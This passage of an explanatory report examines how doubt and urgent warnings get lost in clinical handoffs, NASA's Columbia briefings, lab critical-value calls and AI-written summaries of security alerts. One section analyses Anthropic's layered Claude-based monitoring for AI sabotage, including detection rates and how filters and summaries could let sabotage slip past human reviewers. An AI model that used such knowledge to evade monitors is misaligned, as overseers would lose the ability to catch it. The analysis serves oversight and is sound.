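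A receiver who hears "maybe an abscess" and writes "abscess" removes the doubt for everyone who reads the note. The 2022 count can't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not test what the receivers understood. An explicit label can convey uncertainty to the receiver, though. In an experiment the researchers cite, students felt more anxiety about uncertainty when a handoff used the word "hypothesis" than when it used "diagnosis" for the same case.

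### Diagnostic momentum

Emergency doctors often have to start treatment before test results are back, so their first diagnosis is provisional. *Diagnostic momentum* occurs when such a diagnosis gains acceptance as it passes from team to team, without new evidence. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) reviews how this can happen when a patient moves to a ward.

Suppose an emergency doctor treats a patient's upper stomach pain and writes "gastritis", an inflammation of the stomach lining. The doctor knows that a heart attack can cause similar pain but doesn't write that down. The ward doctor copies the diagnosis into the admission notes and plans the treatment around it. By evening, both teams' notes list gastritis, although only one doctor considered other causes. When the pain returns, the night doctor already has an explanation and less reason to test the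 heart again.

The emergency doctor was not wrong to choose a working label, but should have passed it on as provisional. Kshatri suggests describing the pain and the tests so far, and asking for another blood test for heart damage if the pain comes back. This wording leaves the diagnosis open and gives the night doctor a clear instruction, which suits the pattern Chang and colleagues found.

Treatment can also hide how ill a patient is. A patient with a severe infection may arrive with dangerously low blood pressure, receive fluids and reach the ward with a normal reading. If the ward doctor hears only the latest reading, the patient will seem healthier than they are. Kshatri therefore recommends passing on both the first and the current readings. For tests still under way, the handoff should include what the doctors hope to find out and who will act on the result, not just "scan pending".

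These examples are Kshatri's illustrations, not recorded cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often momentum leads to a wrong diagnosis. The mechanism is plausible because each step is ordinary. Doctors leave out their doubts, as the London records show, and the next team usually has little time to start again.

### I-PASS, letter by letter

The dominant system for structured handoffs in hospitals is I-PASS, a format with five parts. The example below adapts one of Kshatri's cases.

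| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | "Unstable. Her blood pressure was low on arrival and rose after fluids." |
| P | Patient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | "Fever, probably from a urinary infection. Dengue is still possible." |
| A | Action list | "Check her blood pressure and test results within the hour." |
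| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If the pressure falls again, call intensive care." |
| S | Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up the main points and asks questions. |

The last step is a form of *closed-loop communication*, in which the receiver confirms the message and the sender checks the confirmation. (Reading back an urgent test result over the phone is a shorter version.) It addresses the problem in Chicago, where the outgoing interns could not tell what their colleagues had understood. If the receiver's summary omits the most important point, the sender can supply it immediately.

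Receiver synthesis can't restore information the sender never had. If nobody told the dispatcher that a reviewer had dismissed the alert, an officer can repeat "possible gun, east entrance" perfectly and both will think the handoff went well. The officer would have to ask whether anyone has reviewed the alert.

Doctors rarely sum up what they have heard unless trained to do so. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) studied 30 doctors in Geneva, 28 of whom had no handoff training. Each received a standard handoff of four simulated patients. All 30 asked questions, but only one summed up the information, and only for one patient.

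The same doctors then handed over six patients each. They included 52% of the information that three senior doctors considered essential. More than 60% of what they said in the handoffs was not on the senior doctors' list. The 15 supervisors had on average 6.5 more years of experience than the 15 residents, who were still in training, but did no better. The doctors mentioned no contingency plan in 54% of the handoffs. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the senior doctors had listed no contingency plan for three of the study's eight cases.

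The order of information in a handoff also matters. I-PASS begins with severity so that the receiver knows at once how closely to listen. The Geneva doctors began 97% of their handoffs with background and often left severity until the end, where a hurried listener is more likely to miss it. For the same reason, "Nobody has reviewed this alert" probably belongs at the start of a message.

Confirming a handoff is harder over a distance. In *Handoff Communication between Remote Healthcare Facilities* (2020), Helmig, Cox and colleagues tried doing it by email for children with cancer who moved between a hospital in Memphis and two distant clinics. The sender filled in a template, and the receiver replied to confirm the plan. Staff completed both steps in 6 of the first 8 transfers and in all 4 that followed. Their median rating of communication stayed at 3.5 out of 5. The pilot is too small to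 show any effect on patients. Helmig and colleagues consider email unsuitable for emergencies, which rules it out for most gun alerts.

### Does a better handoff prevent harm?

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. For *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the system and then counted errors for another six. The trainee doctors took a two-hour workshop, practised in role plays and received feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. The hospitals also put up posters and built the format into their written handoff documents.

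Research nurses looked for errors by checking medical records and orders five days a week and collecting reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm not due to error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
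| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small changes in medication errors and in harm not due to error could easily be chance. Handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without I-PASS. The hospitals may have adopted other safety measures during the same 18 months, and people often work more carefully when they know that someone is counting errors. Starmer and colleagues reduced some of these problems by comparing the same seasons and staggering the start dates across hospitals. They also point out that harm not due to error barely changed. This makes it less likely that nurses had generally changed how they recorded harm, but another successful safety campaign would have produced the same pattern.

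The nurses who gathered the incidents also knew which period they were in. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the five-letter mnemonic, the training or the observation.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The two hospitals with the highest starting error rates accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Errors in taking medical histories and examining patients fell from 43 to 0, which seems too abrupt for better handoffs alone to explain and may partly reflect a change in how the reviewers classified errors.

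A stricter test came from Argentina, where six paediatric intensive care units adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS in random order in 2018 and 2019. Staff included more of the required information in their handoffs, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. The results are compatible with anything from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as the 30% reduction in North America looks unlikely for these units. Intensive care staff already watch patients closely and may catch many mistakes that a poor handoff would cause elsewhere. Some units may also have started to improve before their turn to adopt I-PASS.

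Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, similarly found that surgeons' teams improved on eight of nine measures of handoff content, but readmissions and complications did not differ significantly. The study covered 705 electronic handoffs, and the teams were still doing better 18 months later.

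*Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) examined whether patients do worse when one emergency doctor hands them to another, as might be expected if handoffs were a major cause of serious harm. The study covered 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec City that ended in hospital admission, about half of which involved a handoff. After adjusting for differences such as age, other illnesses and urgency, the researchers found an 11% higher risk of death in the handoff group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Admissions to intensive care and length of stay were similar in both groups.

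Adadja and colleagues' data don't quite justify their conclusion that hospitals should look to other parts of emergency care for improvements. The range for the risk of death runs from 6% lower to 30% higher. For patients with a 9% risk of dying, a 30% increase would mean almost three extra deaths per 100. The study also compared patients with and without a handoff between emergency doctors, rather than good handoffs with bad ones. Every patient went on to a hospital team, so even the comparison group went through the kind of transfer that worries Kshatri.

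There is fairly strong evidence that training and a fixed format make handoffs more complete. The evidence that this prevents harm is weaker and depends heavily on one large study without a control group. An organisation that adopts such a format for AI alerts should therefore measure how often people respond wrongly to alerts, as well as how complete the messages are.

### A place for "how sure are we?"

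I-PASS has no letter for how sure the doctor is of the diagnosis. Illness severity comes closest, but a doctor can be sure or unsure of the diagnosis however ill the patient is. A contingency plan can imply doubt, but "if the pressure falls, call intensive care" makes sense even when the diagnosis is certain.

The patient summary can express doubt, as in the dengue example, but the format doesn't require it. Starmer and colleagues checked written handoffs for nine elements, including allergies, medication and dated test results, but certainty was not one of them. A doctor, or an AI tool that drafts handoff notes, could include all nine and still present "gastritis" as a settled fact.

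Chen and colleagues propose adding a box under the working diagnosis where the doctor rates certainty from 1 to 10. They accept that one doctor's 9 may not equal another's, and that busy staff may resent another box. Still, a hospital could compare the ratings with the final diagnoses and learn what a 9 usually means, which it couldn't do with only the word "pneumonia". The proposal had not been tried when they published it.

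Some children's doctors have used a yes-or-no label instead. In *Declaring Uncertainty*, Ipsaro, Patel and colleagues developed a process for identifying children on a hospital ward whose diagnosis was uncertain and making sure that both doctors and nurses knew who they were. Related work on 200 such children defined an uncertain diagnosis as one likely to change in a way that would also change the treatment. Of these children, 5% needed an emergency response team and 3.5% moved to intensive care. Those figures can't show whether a label helped the children.

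The definition is useful because it links doubt to action. A doctor needs to warn the next shift when unsure whether a patient has gastritis or a heart attack, but not when unsure which of two viruses with the same treatment the patient has. Similarly, for a camera alert, doubt about whether an object is a phone or a gun matters far more than doubt about whether it is a phone or a wallet.

A label can also prompt someone to look again. For *Conversations on diagnostic uncertainty and its management among pediatric acute care physicians*, Patel, Ipsaro and Brady (2022) interviewed emergency and ward doctors, who described taking a "diagnostic pause" to reconsider a case. A handoff is a natural time for one because the incoming doctor has not yet committed to an answer.

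Becker's ASC's *Parents of pediatric patients less likely to follow instructions* describes an experiment in which parents read one of three versions of a doctor's explanation. When the doctor admitted uncertainty openly, for example by saying "I don't know", parents had less trust in the doctor's competence and were less likely to follow the advice. They reacted better when the doctor listed several possible illnesses or named the most likely one. Colleagues may be more tolerant than parents, but a reviewer who fears looking incompetent has the same reason to hide doubt. The reviewer would probably find it easier to say "It could be a phone or a gun, and I can't tell from this frame" than "I don't know", and the longer answer gives the officer more information.

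## Summaries between stages, written by people and by AI

A reviewer who writes "It could be a phone or a gun, and I can't tell from this frame" has given both the doubt and the reason for it. Whoever passes the message on will probably shorten it, perhaps to "Reviewer couldn't rule out a gun." That is accurate and quick to read, but the officer who receives it can't tell from it that the object could be a phone or that the image was poor.

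The junior doctors in the British handoff experiment lost facts because they forgot them, whereas people who write summaries leave facts out on purpose, usually for good reasons. They have to guess which facts the reader will need.

### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon call this process *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1993; first published in 1958). It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The next person can check whether the message makes sense and fits with other messages, but mostly has to trust whoever wrote it.

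This gives the writer a lot of influence. A safety officer who chooses whether to write "possible gun" or "student with phone" largely determines what the police will do, although the police formally make that decision.

Organisations can't function without some uncertainty absorption. A police commander who had to interpret every video frame would gain nothing from having reviewers. But once the evidence is gone, a weak conclusion looks the same as a strong one. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is, and that it can do harm if it makes them overconfident.

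### The Columbia briefings

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented example. During its launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report traces the engineers' doubts about the damage through several briefings.

A team of engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that other engineers had calibrated on much smaller debris. They had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit but never got them, so they had to guess where the foam had struck. They wrote in the title of one slide that test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested that the model overstated damage. Near the bottom of the slide, they gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, so the model's result was an extrapolation to a piece 640 times as large.

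A manager who had heard the briefing then summarised it aloud for the team in charge of the mission. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but left out the engineers' specific reason for doubt, and emphasised that the analysis did not show heat burning through the wing. The chair of the meeting restated this as no catastrophic damage and, at most, some tiles to replace, without mentioning the uncertainty.

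On February 1, Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that NASA activated the investigation board under a plan it had made after losing the shuttle Challenger 17 years earlier.

The board concluded that explanations and supporting information get filtered out as they move from analysts to managers to senior leaders. But a clearer slide might not have changed the outcome. Managers already thought of foam strikes as a maintenance problem and did not pursue the requests for pictures. The danger was also less obvious at the time than in hindsight. Dunbar and Garud's *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* describes a mission team that struggled during the flight to work out what events meant.

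Still, the manager could have passed on the reason for the doubt. Nearly every engineering analysis involves "a lot of uncertainty", so the phrase gives a manager little cause to act. A manager who was told "we tested this on pieces 640 times smaller" would have an obvious reason to ask whether the results applied to the larger piece.

### One alert, shortened twice

The same thing can happen to a camera alert in two steps.

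| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | "10:42, camera 12, east entrance. Detector score 0.71, gun. Reviewer: probably a phone, but the hand hides half of it. Undecided. Camera 13, which would show the other side, is offline." | 31 |
| One sentence | "Detector reported a possible gun at the east entrance, and a reviewer could not rule it out." | 17 |
| Subject line | "Possible gun, east entrance" | 4 |

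Every word of the one-sentence version is true, but it reverses the reviewer's meaning. The reviewer thought the object was probably harmless, while "could not rule it out" sounds like a warning. The sentence also omits that the camera covering the other angle was broken, so nobody could have seen anything from that side. Without that fact, a reader may assume that someone has checked the other angle, or may take the lack of a second sighting as a sign that there is no gun.

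The subject line no longer shows that a human looked at the image. Suppose the district's records show that reviewers write "undecided, probably a phone" on 30% of false alerts and 10% of true ones. The earlier odds of a gun, 9 to 100, then become 0.9 to 30, or about a 3% chance. An officer who takes the subject line for a confirmed alert would assume a 63% chance, about 20 times too high.

The length of the summary is only part of the problem, because both writers had room to include the doubt but used the words for something else. "Unconfirmed gun alert, east entrance: reviewer thinks it's a phone, but the second camera is offline" has 16 words, one fewer than the misleading sentence. "Gun alert unconfirmed, east entrance" is a better subject line and only one word longer than the original.

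### When a language model writes the summary

Language models can now write these summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether the models draw broader conclusions than the texts they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were of scientific abstracts and 600 were of full articles.

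The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first describes a whole category, such as "patients", instead of the people in the study, the second puts a result in the present tense, as if it held everywhere, and the third turns a finding into a recommendation. For example, the conclusion of one drug trial was that two specific doses improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although the quoted conclusion did not mention safety.

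Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but those from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not.

When the instructions warned against introducing inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

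| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess at the reason, but they compare it to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one. Adding "be accurate" to the instructions may therefore not protect an organisation's alerts. Lowering the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their wording is, seems more promising. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

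People did better than the models in this study. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, so a press officer might exaggerate more than they did, and a dispatcher in a hurry might leave out more.

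These results don't directly measure how often models remove hedges, because many of the overly broad summaries still contained words like "suggests" or "may". Minor and serious changes also count equally. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" often does no harm. In an alert, though, a change of tense can be dangerous. If "a man was holding a dark object" becomes "a man is holding a dark object", an officer may arrive expecting him to still be holding it.

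The models are also at least a year and a half old. Newer models in the study generally did worse than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most of the other new models, so there is no clear trend to extend to today's models. An organisation would have to test the model it uses.

Small error rates add up when one summary feeds another. Given a simple request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 medical abstracts that had a narrow conclusion. At that rate, about 56% of the narrow conclusions would survive three summaries in a row. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80, and at that rate about 6% would survive. Real chains may behave differently, since a summary of a summary has less left to distort. Passing on the original text each time, as the British doctors did with their printed sheet, avoids the problem.

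One possible cause is how developers train these models. People rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones. They didn't test this explanation.

### AI-written clinical notes

Hospitals have tested language models on handoff notes, which are more like alerts. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 emergency patients admitted to a New York hospital to test a system that wrote notes for the doctors taking over on the wards.

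Three emergency doctors reviewed 50 of these AI notes and rated them an average of 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for notes by physicians. They judged none of the AI notes to be a critical safety risk, but with only 50 notes, the true rate of such risks could be as high as about 6%.

The ranking was reversed on three automated measures, where the AI notes scored higher than the physicians' notes. These measures compare a note's wording and content with a reference text, and a note can match the record closely but still omit a fact the next doctor needs. A hospital that relied on such scores would have concluded that the AI notes were better.

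*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports the errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, while 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented details and 47% omitted clinically relevant information. Omissions were most common in the patient's history and physical examination findings, which are the evidence for the diagnosis.

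GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may make far fewer errors. The type of error still matters, because a doctor who knows the patient may notice an invented symptom, but nothing in a summary shows where a finding is missing.

### AI reviewers before human ones

AI companies now use several layers of AI to review alerts about their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company checks for misbehaviour when its employees use its Claude models to write code.

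1. A Claude model reviews a sample of Claude's actions and raises about 10,000 flags a week.
2. Another Claude model removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A Claude-based tool summarises the remaining transcripts, in several rounds.
4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

The researcher sees the original evidence for about 1 flag in 500. If 5 of the 10,000 flags pointed to real sabotage and the researcher picked 20 flags at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five would be about 1%. A sensible researcher would use the summaries to choose which flags to check, so finding the sabotage depends almost entirely on how well the filter and the summaries preserve the warning signs.

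In Anthropic's tests, the model that raises the flags caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and 98% and 100% of the attacks in two smaller sets. The company had not tested the filter this way, so 91% is an upper limit for the whole process on attacks of that kind. If the filter kept 95% of the real cases, the summaries made 90% of those recognisable and the researcher noticed 90% of the recognisable ones, the process would catch about 70%.

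The volume has since grown to about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or 1 in 2,000, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The monitoring may not cover exactly the same activity as in February, however. According to the same paper, Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

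Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitoring systems, and they want governments to require more disclosure. Their concern about shared blind spots is still reasonable, because in Anthropic's February process Claude models did the work, raised the flags, filtered them and wrote the summaries. If these models all tend to classify a certain kind of action as harmless, three layers of checking may protect little more than one.

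Having people do the first review would not necessarily work better, since they can get bored and an AI reviewer doesn't. Claude often asks employees to approve a command before running it, and Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. The company thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop paying close attention.

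### Could anyone read it all?

AI companies have a strong defence for summarising alerts, because nobody could read all the originals. If each flag took five minutes to read, 10,000 flags a week would keep about 21 people busy full-time, and 100,000 would need more than 200. Reading everything the monitors had not flagged would not be feasible.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an even larger review. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. One person would need about 1,100 working years to read 133 million chats at one minute each, but could read the 1,197 transcripts in five weeks at ten minutes each.

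In that case, AI made human review possible, but only because the raw transcripts still existed; the system had not recorded the original flags. Summarising does much less damage when the reader can open the source and the organisation can search it again. But people still have to know to look, and a summary that omits the original doubts gives them no reason to.

Summaries also suit some tasks better than others. Gaube and colleagues note that longer-term oversight, such as checking whether a system treats groups of people fairly, often relies on data combined over days or weeks. That work doesn't require every detail of every case, but an officer deciding whether to draw a weapon needs the details of the case at hand.

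The argument from volume is weak for a school district. Even 5,000 alerts over two school years would average about 14 per school day across the district, and only a few of those would reach the police. An officer can read the full 31-word record in the example above in about ten seconds.

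## Urgent results that must reach someone who acts

A complete record helps only if someone opens it and acts. Hospital laboratories face this problem when a result means that a patient could die within hours. According to CLN, a laboratory medicine publication, accreditors define a *critical value* as an abnormal result that is life-threatening and requires a rapid response. Staff who find one must tell a responsible clinician at once instead of leaving it in the patient's record. Radiologists do the same for certain findings on scans.

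### From the laboratory to the patient

A blood potassium level of 6.8 millimoles per litre is high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The laboratory's software compares each result with a cut-off that the hospital sets for itself. In *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit* (Paxton, 2008), the pathologist Paul Valenstein says that hospitals often copy their neighbours' cut-offs. The median laboratory treats potassium above 6.2 as critical, but a tenth use 6 or lower and another tenth use 6.5 or higher. At the largest hospital Valenstein's group served, 4% of patients with a level of 6.2 died within 24 hours, compared with 1% of those with a level of 5. As with a gun alert, the word "critical" alone doesn't show how high the cut-off was.

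Many laboratories check the result before telling anyone. In *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals*, a survey in Kuwait, 91% of participants reported that staff re-tested critical values. A second run can expose a fault in the first, but if the sample is damaged, the machine will probably give the same wrong answer. Running a gun detector twice on one blurred frame has the same weakness. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* describes a Chinese hospital where technicians could also check the sample's quality and the patient's earlier results, either of which might reveal the damage.

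*Notification of critical results* examined 3,545 notifications at 121 laboratories and found that the typical laboratory took 5 minutes to reach someone by phone once the test was complete. That is short compared with the almost one hour that has usually passed since someone drew the blood, so the speed of the call is rarely the main problem. Finding the right person is harder. Paxton reports that staff in the same audit gave up on a small percentage of calls. A doctor who ordered a test while covering for a colleague may no longer be responsible for the patient when the result arrives. Incident reports in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory include calls to the wrong doctor or number, doctors who responded late, and many cases in which the laboratory never reported the result.

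The person who answers should repeat the message. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) traces this practice to pilots and air traffic control. At Baystate Health System, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*, the receiver gives a name or ID number and reads back the patient's name, the test, the value and the units. The technician then records who took the call, when, and that the receiver read the result back.

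Such a record shows who knew about a result, but a missing entry could mean either that a doctor missed the report or that they read it without making a note. At an Australian emergency department studied in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, staff documented seeing 71% of 1,654 radiology reports in the month before the hospital introduced an electronic system for recording this.

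If nobody answers, staff need someone else to call. For outpatients, the Chinese hospital's technicians tried the patient or family first, then the doctor who ordered the test, then the hospital's emergency centre. Of the 69 Nigerian laboratories in *Critical values notification*, 51 had no procedure for an unreachable caregiver. Of the 38 that used the phone, 29 had no read-back policy. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* reports that failed notifications at a Spanish hospital fell considerably, especially for outpatients, when the laboratory could turn to the emergency medical service as a last resort.

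### What US hospitals must do

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, leaves most of these steps to each hospital. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require written procedures that define the hospital's critical results, who reports them to whom, and how long reporting may take. The hospital must also evaluate whether staff report on time. The requirements set no time limit, and they don't cover how certain a result is or what staff should do if it changes.

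An older rule required staff who received a critical result by word of mouth to write it down and read it back before acting on it. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) list that rule as deleted from January 2026. The accompanying standard note doesn't specify whether a more direct requirement has replaced the rule or the matter has moved to the guide that inspectors use. In *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar about the new manual, the Commission told hospitals that its expectations for compliance had not changed, so the deletion is a poor reason to stop reading results back.

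### Alerts that doctors opened and didn't act on

A phone call and a read-back can show that a clinician has the result, but it is harder to find out whether the clinician then acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a VA hospital in Houston and its satellite clinics. When a radiologist marked a scan as needing action, the software alerted the clinician who had ordered it. The researchers recorded whether any recipient opened each alert within two weeks. They then searched the patient's record for a response within four weeks, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If they found none, they phoned the clinician to ask.

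| | Action within four weeks | No timely action | Share without timely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opened the alert | 908 | 71 | 7.3% |
| Nobody opened the alert | 196 | 21 | 9.7% |

The difference between the two rows could easily be due to chance. Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that did not get timely action. A manager who followed up only the unopened alerts would have checked 217 cases and found just the other 21 failures.

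Most of the 217 didn't need chasing, because clinicians had learned of the result in another way. For example, for 74 unopened alerts to trainee doctors, the patient's record showed a response. The trainee had responded in 34 of these cases, and someone else had in the other 40.

The software's design probably contributed to the failures. An alert vanished from the inbox as soon as someone opened it, so a doctor who read one between appointments and meant to order a scan later had no reminder. Singh and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, keeping each alert on screen until the clinician signs a statement of what they have done about it.

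Few of these results were emergencies, but many were serious. Of the 92 neglected alerts, 62 involved a suspected new cancer. Nine months after the scans, 26 had led to a new diagnosis, 11 of them cancer. A week after the researchers' phone calls, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in only half of the 92 cases.

*Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) found the same pattern in 1,163 alerts from four kinds of blood test. Clinicians failed to act within 30 days on 6.4% of the alerts they had opened and 10.1% of those they hadn't, a difference that again could be due to chance. By those percentages, clinicians had opened about 67 of the 79 neglected alerts. The odds of neglect were seven times as high when the result pointed to a new diagnosis as when the illness was already known. Patients with a known illness may already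 have been in treatment, but alerts matter most for new cases.

### Two recipients, each waiting for the other

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a scan in Houston, the software also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard, but this doesn't seem to have worked. Nobody opened 24% of the alerts sent to two people, compared with 12% of those sent to one. Nobody took timely action on 8.7% of the alerts sent to two people, compared with 6.6% of those sent to one.

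The second difference is small enough to be due to chance. After Singh and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as the type of scan, the odds of neglect were about twice as high with two recipients as with one, but the plausible range was from barely higher to three and a half times as high. The evidence that a second recipient does harm is therefore modest.

The evidence that a second recipient failed to help is stronger. The researchers counted an alert as handled if either person acted. If two people each overlooked 6.6% of alerts independently, both would overlook the same one only about 0.4% of the time. The actual rate was 20 times as high, so the failures must have been linked. Each recipient may have assumed that the other would act, and seven of the clinicians the researchers phoned said unprompted that the result was someone else's responsibility. Patients with several doctors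 may also have been harder to follow up for other reasons.

Singh and colleagues recommend that every institution decide in advance who must act on an abnormal result. When a gun alert goes to both a safety officer and a principal, it could name the officer as the person who must respond and mark the principal's copy "for information only". Otherwise each may see the other's name and assume the other will respond.

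Clinicians neglected 11.3% of the alerts that arrived only electronically, but only 1.5% of those a radiologist also phoned about. The choice of cases must explain part of this gap, because radiologists phoned mainly about life-threatening findings, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

### What researchers have learned since

The Houston studies covered one VA hospital and had no comparison with paper records, so they can't show whether electronic alerts made things better or worse. Their failure rates may also be lower than usual. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) cites earlier research in which the share of abnormal results without timely follow-up ranged as high as 62% for laboratory tests and 36% for radiology.

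One likely cause is the number of alerts. Nextgov's *VA Doctors Suffer From Electronic Information Overload* (2013) reports a survey in which VA clinicians received a median of 63 alerts a day, which would take about an hour to read at one minute each. About 70% of the clinicians said they received more than they could manage, and 30% said they had missed results in a way that delayed care. According to I.M. Matters (2013), the researchers invited 5,001 practitioners and asked about the previous year. The 30% figure may be too low because clinicians can't report results they never noticed, or too high if those with bad experiences were more likely to answer.

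Later work has looked for missed follow-up instead of unopened messages. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which software searched records for patients whose follow-up seemed late. Someone then emailed the clinician, phoned if that failed, and finally told the clinic's director. Patients received follow-up and diagnoses sooner. Some clinicians still didn't respond, so the system needed a further backup.

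A tracking system can only find results that someone has entered. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which analysed the VA's own investigations, mentions a melanoma finding that nobody had entered into the biopsy tracking system. In five other cases, a tracking system caught a missed result, but only after a delay.

Since 2015, the VA has also required its clinicians to tell patients, who have the strongest reason to ask questions, about their results. Clinicians must report abnormal results that require action within 7 days and other results within 14 days.

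### When the result changes

All these studies treat a result as fixed once the laboratory or radiologist has sent it, but some results turn out to be wrong. High potassium is a common example. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, and it leaks out if they burst during the blood draw or on the way to the laboratory. The machine then correctly measures a level of 6.8 in the tube, although the patient's level may be normal. Treating the patient for high potassium could push their level dangerously low.

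A technician who suspects this can add a comment, such as "sample damaged, please draw another". But Baystate's read-back covers only the patient, test, value and units, so a nurse can repeat all four correctly without passing the comment on to the doctor.

Other results are still preliminary when the laboratory phones them in. About half the laboratories in the College of American Pathologists' audit phoned critical values before releasing them from the laboratory's computer, and those values reached caregivers slightly sooner. Frank Schneider, who co-wrote the audit, told Paxton that if checking a result takes 15 minutes, it makes more sense to call right away. That is reasonable for a patient whose heart may be failing, provided the caller says "not yet verified" and gives a time for the second call. Valenstein points out that most of the delay occurs before the result exists, so a short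 wait for a verified result would make little difference for many patients.

The same problem occurs with scans, over a longer period. In many teaching hospitals, a trainee reads scans overnight and a senior radiologist issues the final report in the morning. Suppose the trainee reports no bleeding in a patient's brain at 2:00, and the emergency doctor sends the patient home at 3:00 and finishes work at 7:00. At 9:00 the senior radiologist finds a small bleed and corrects the report. The record is now correct, but the doctor who relied on the first version is asleep and the patient is at home.

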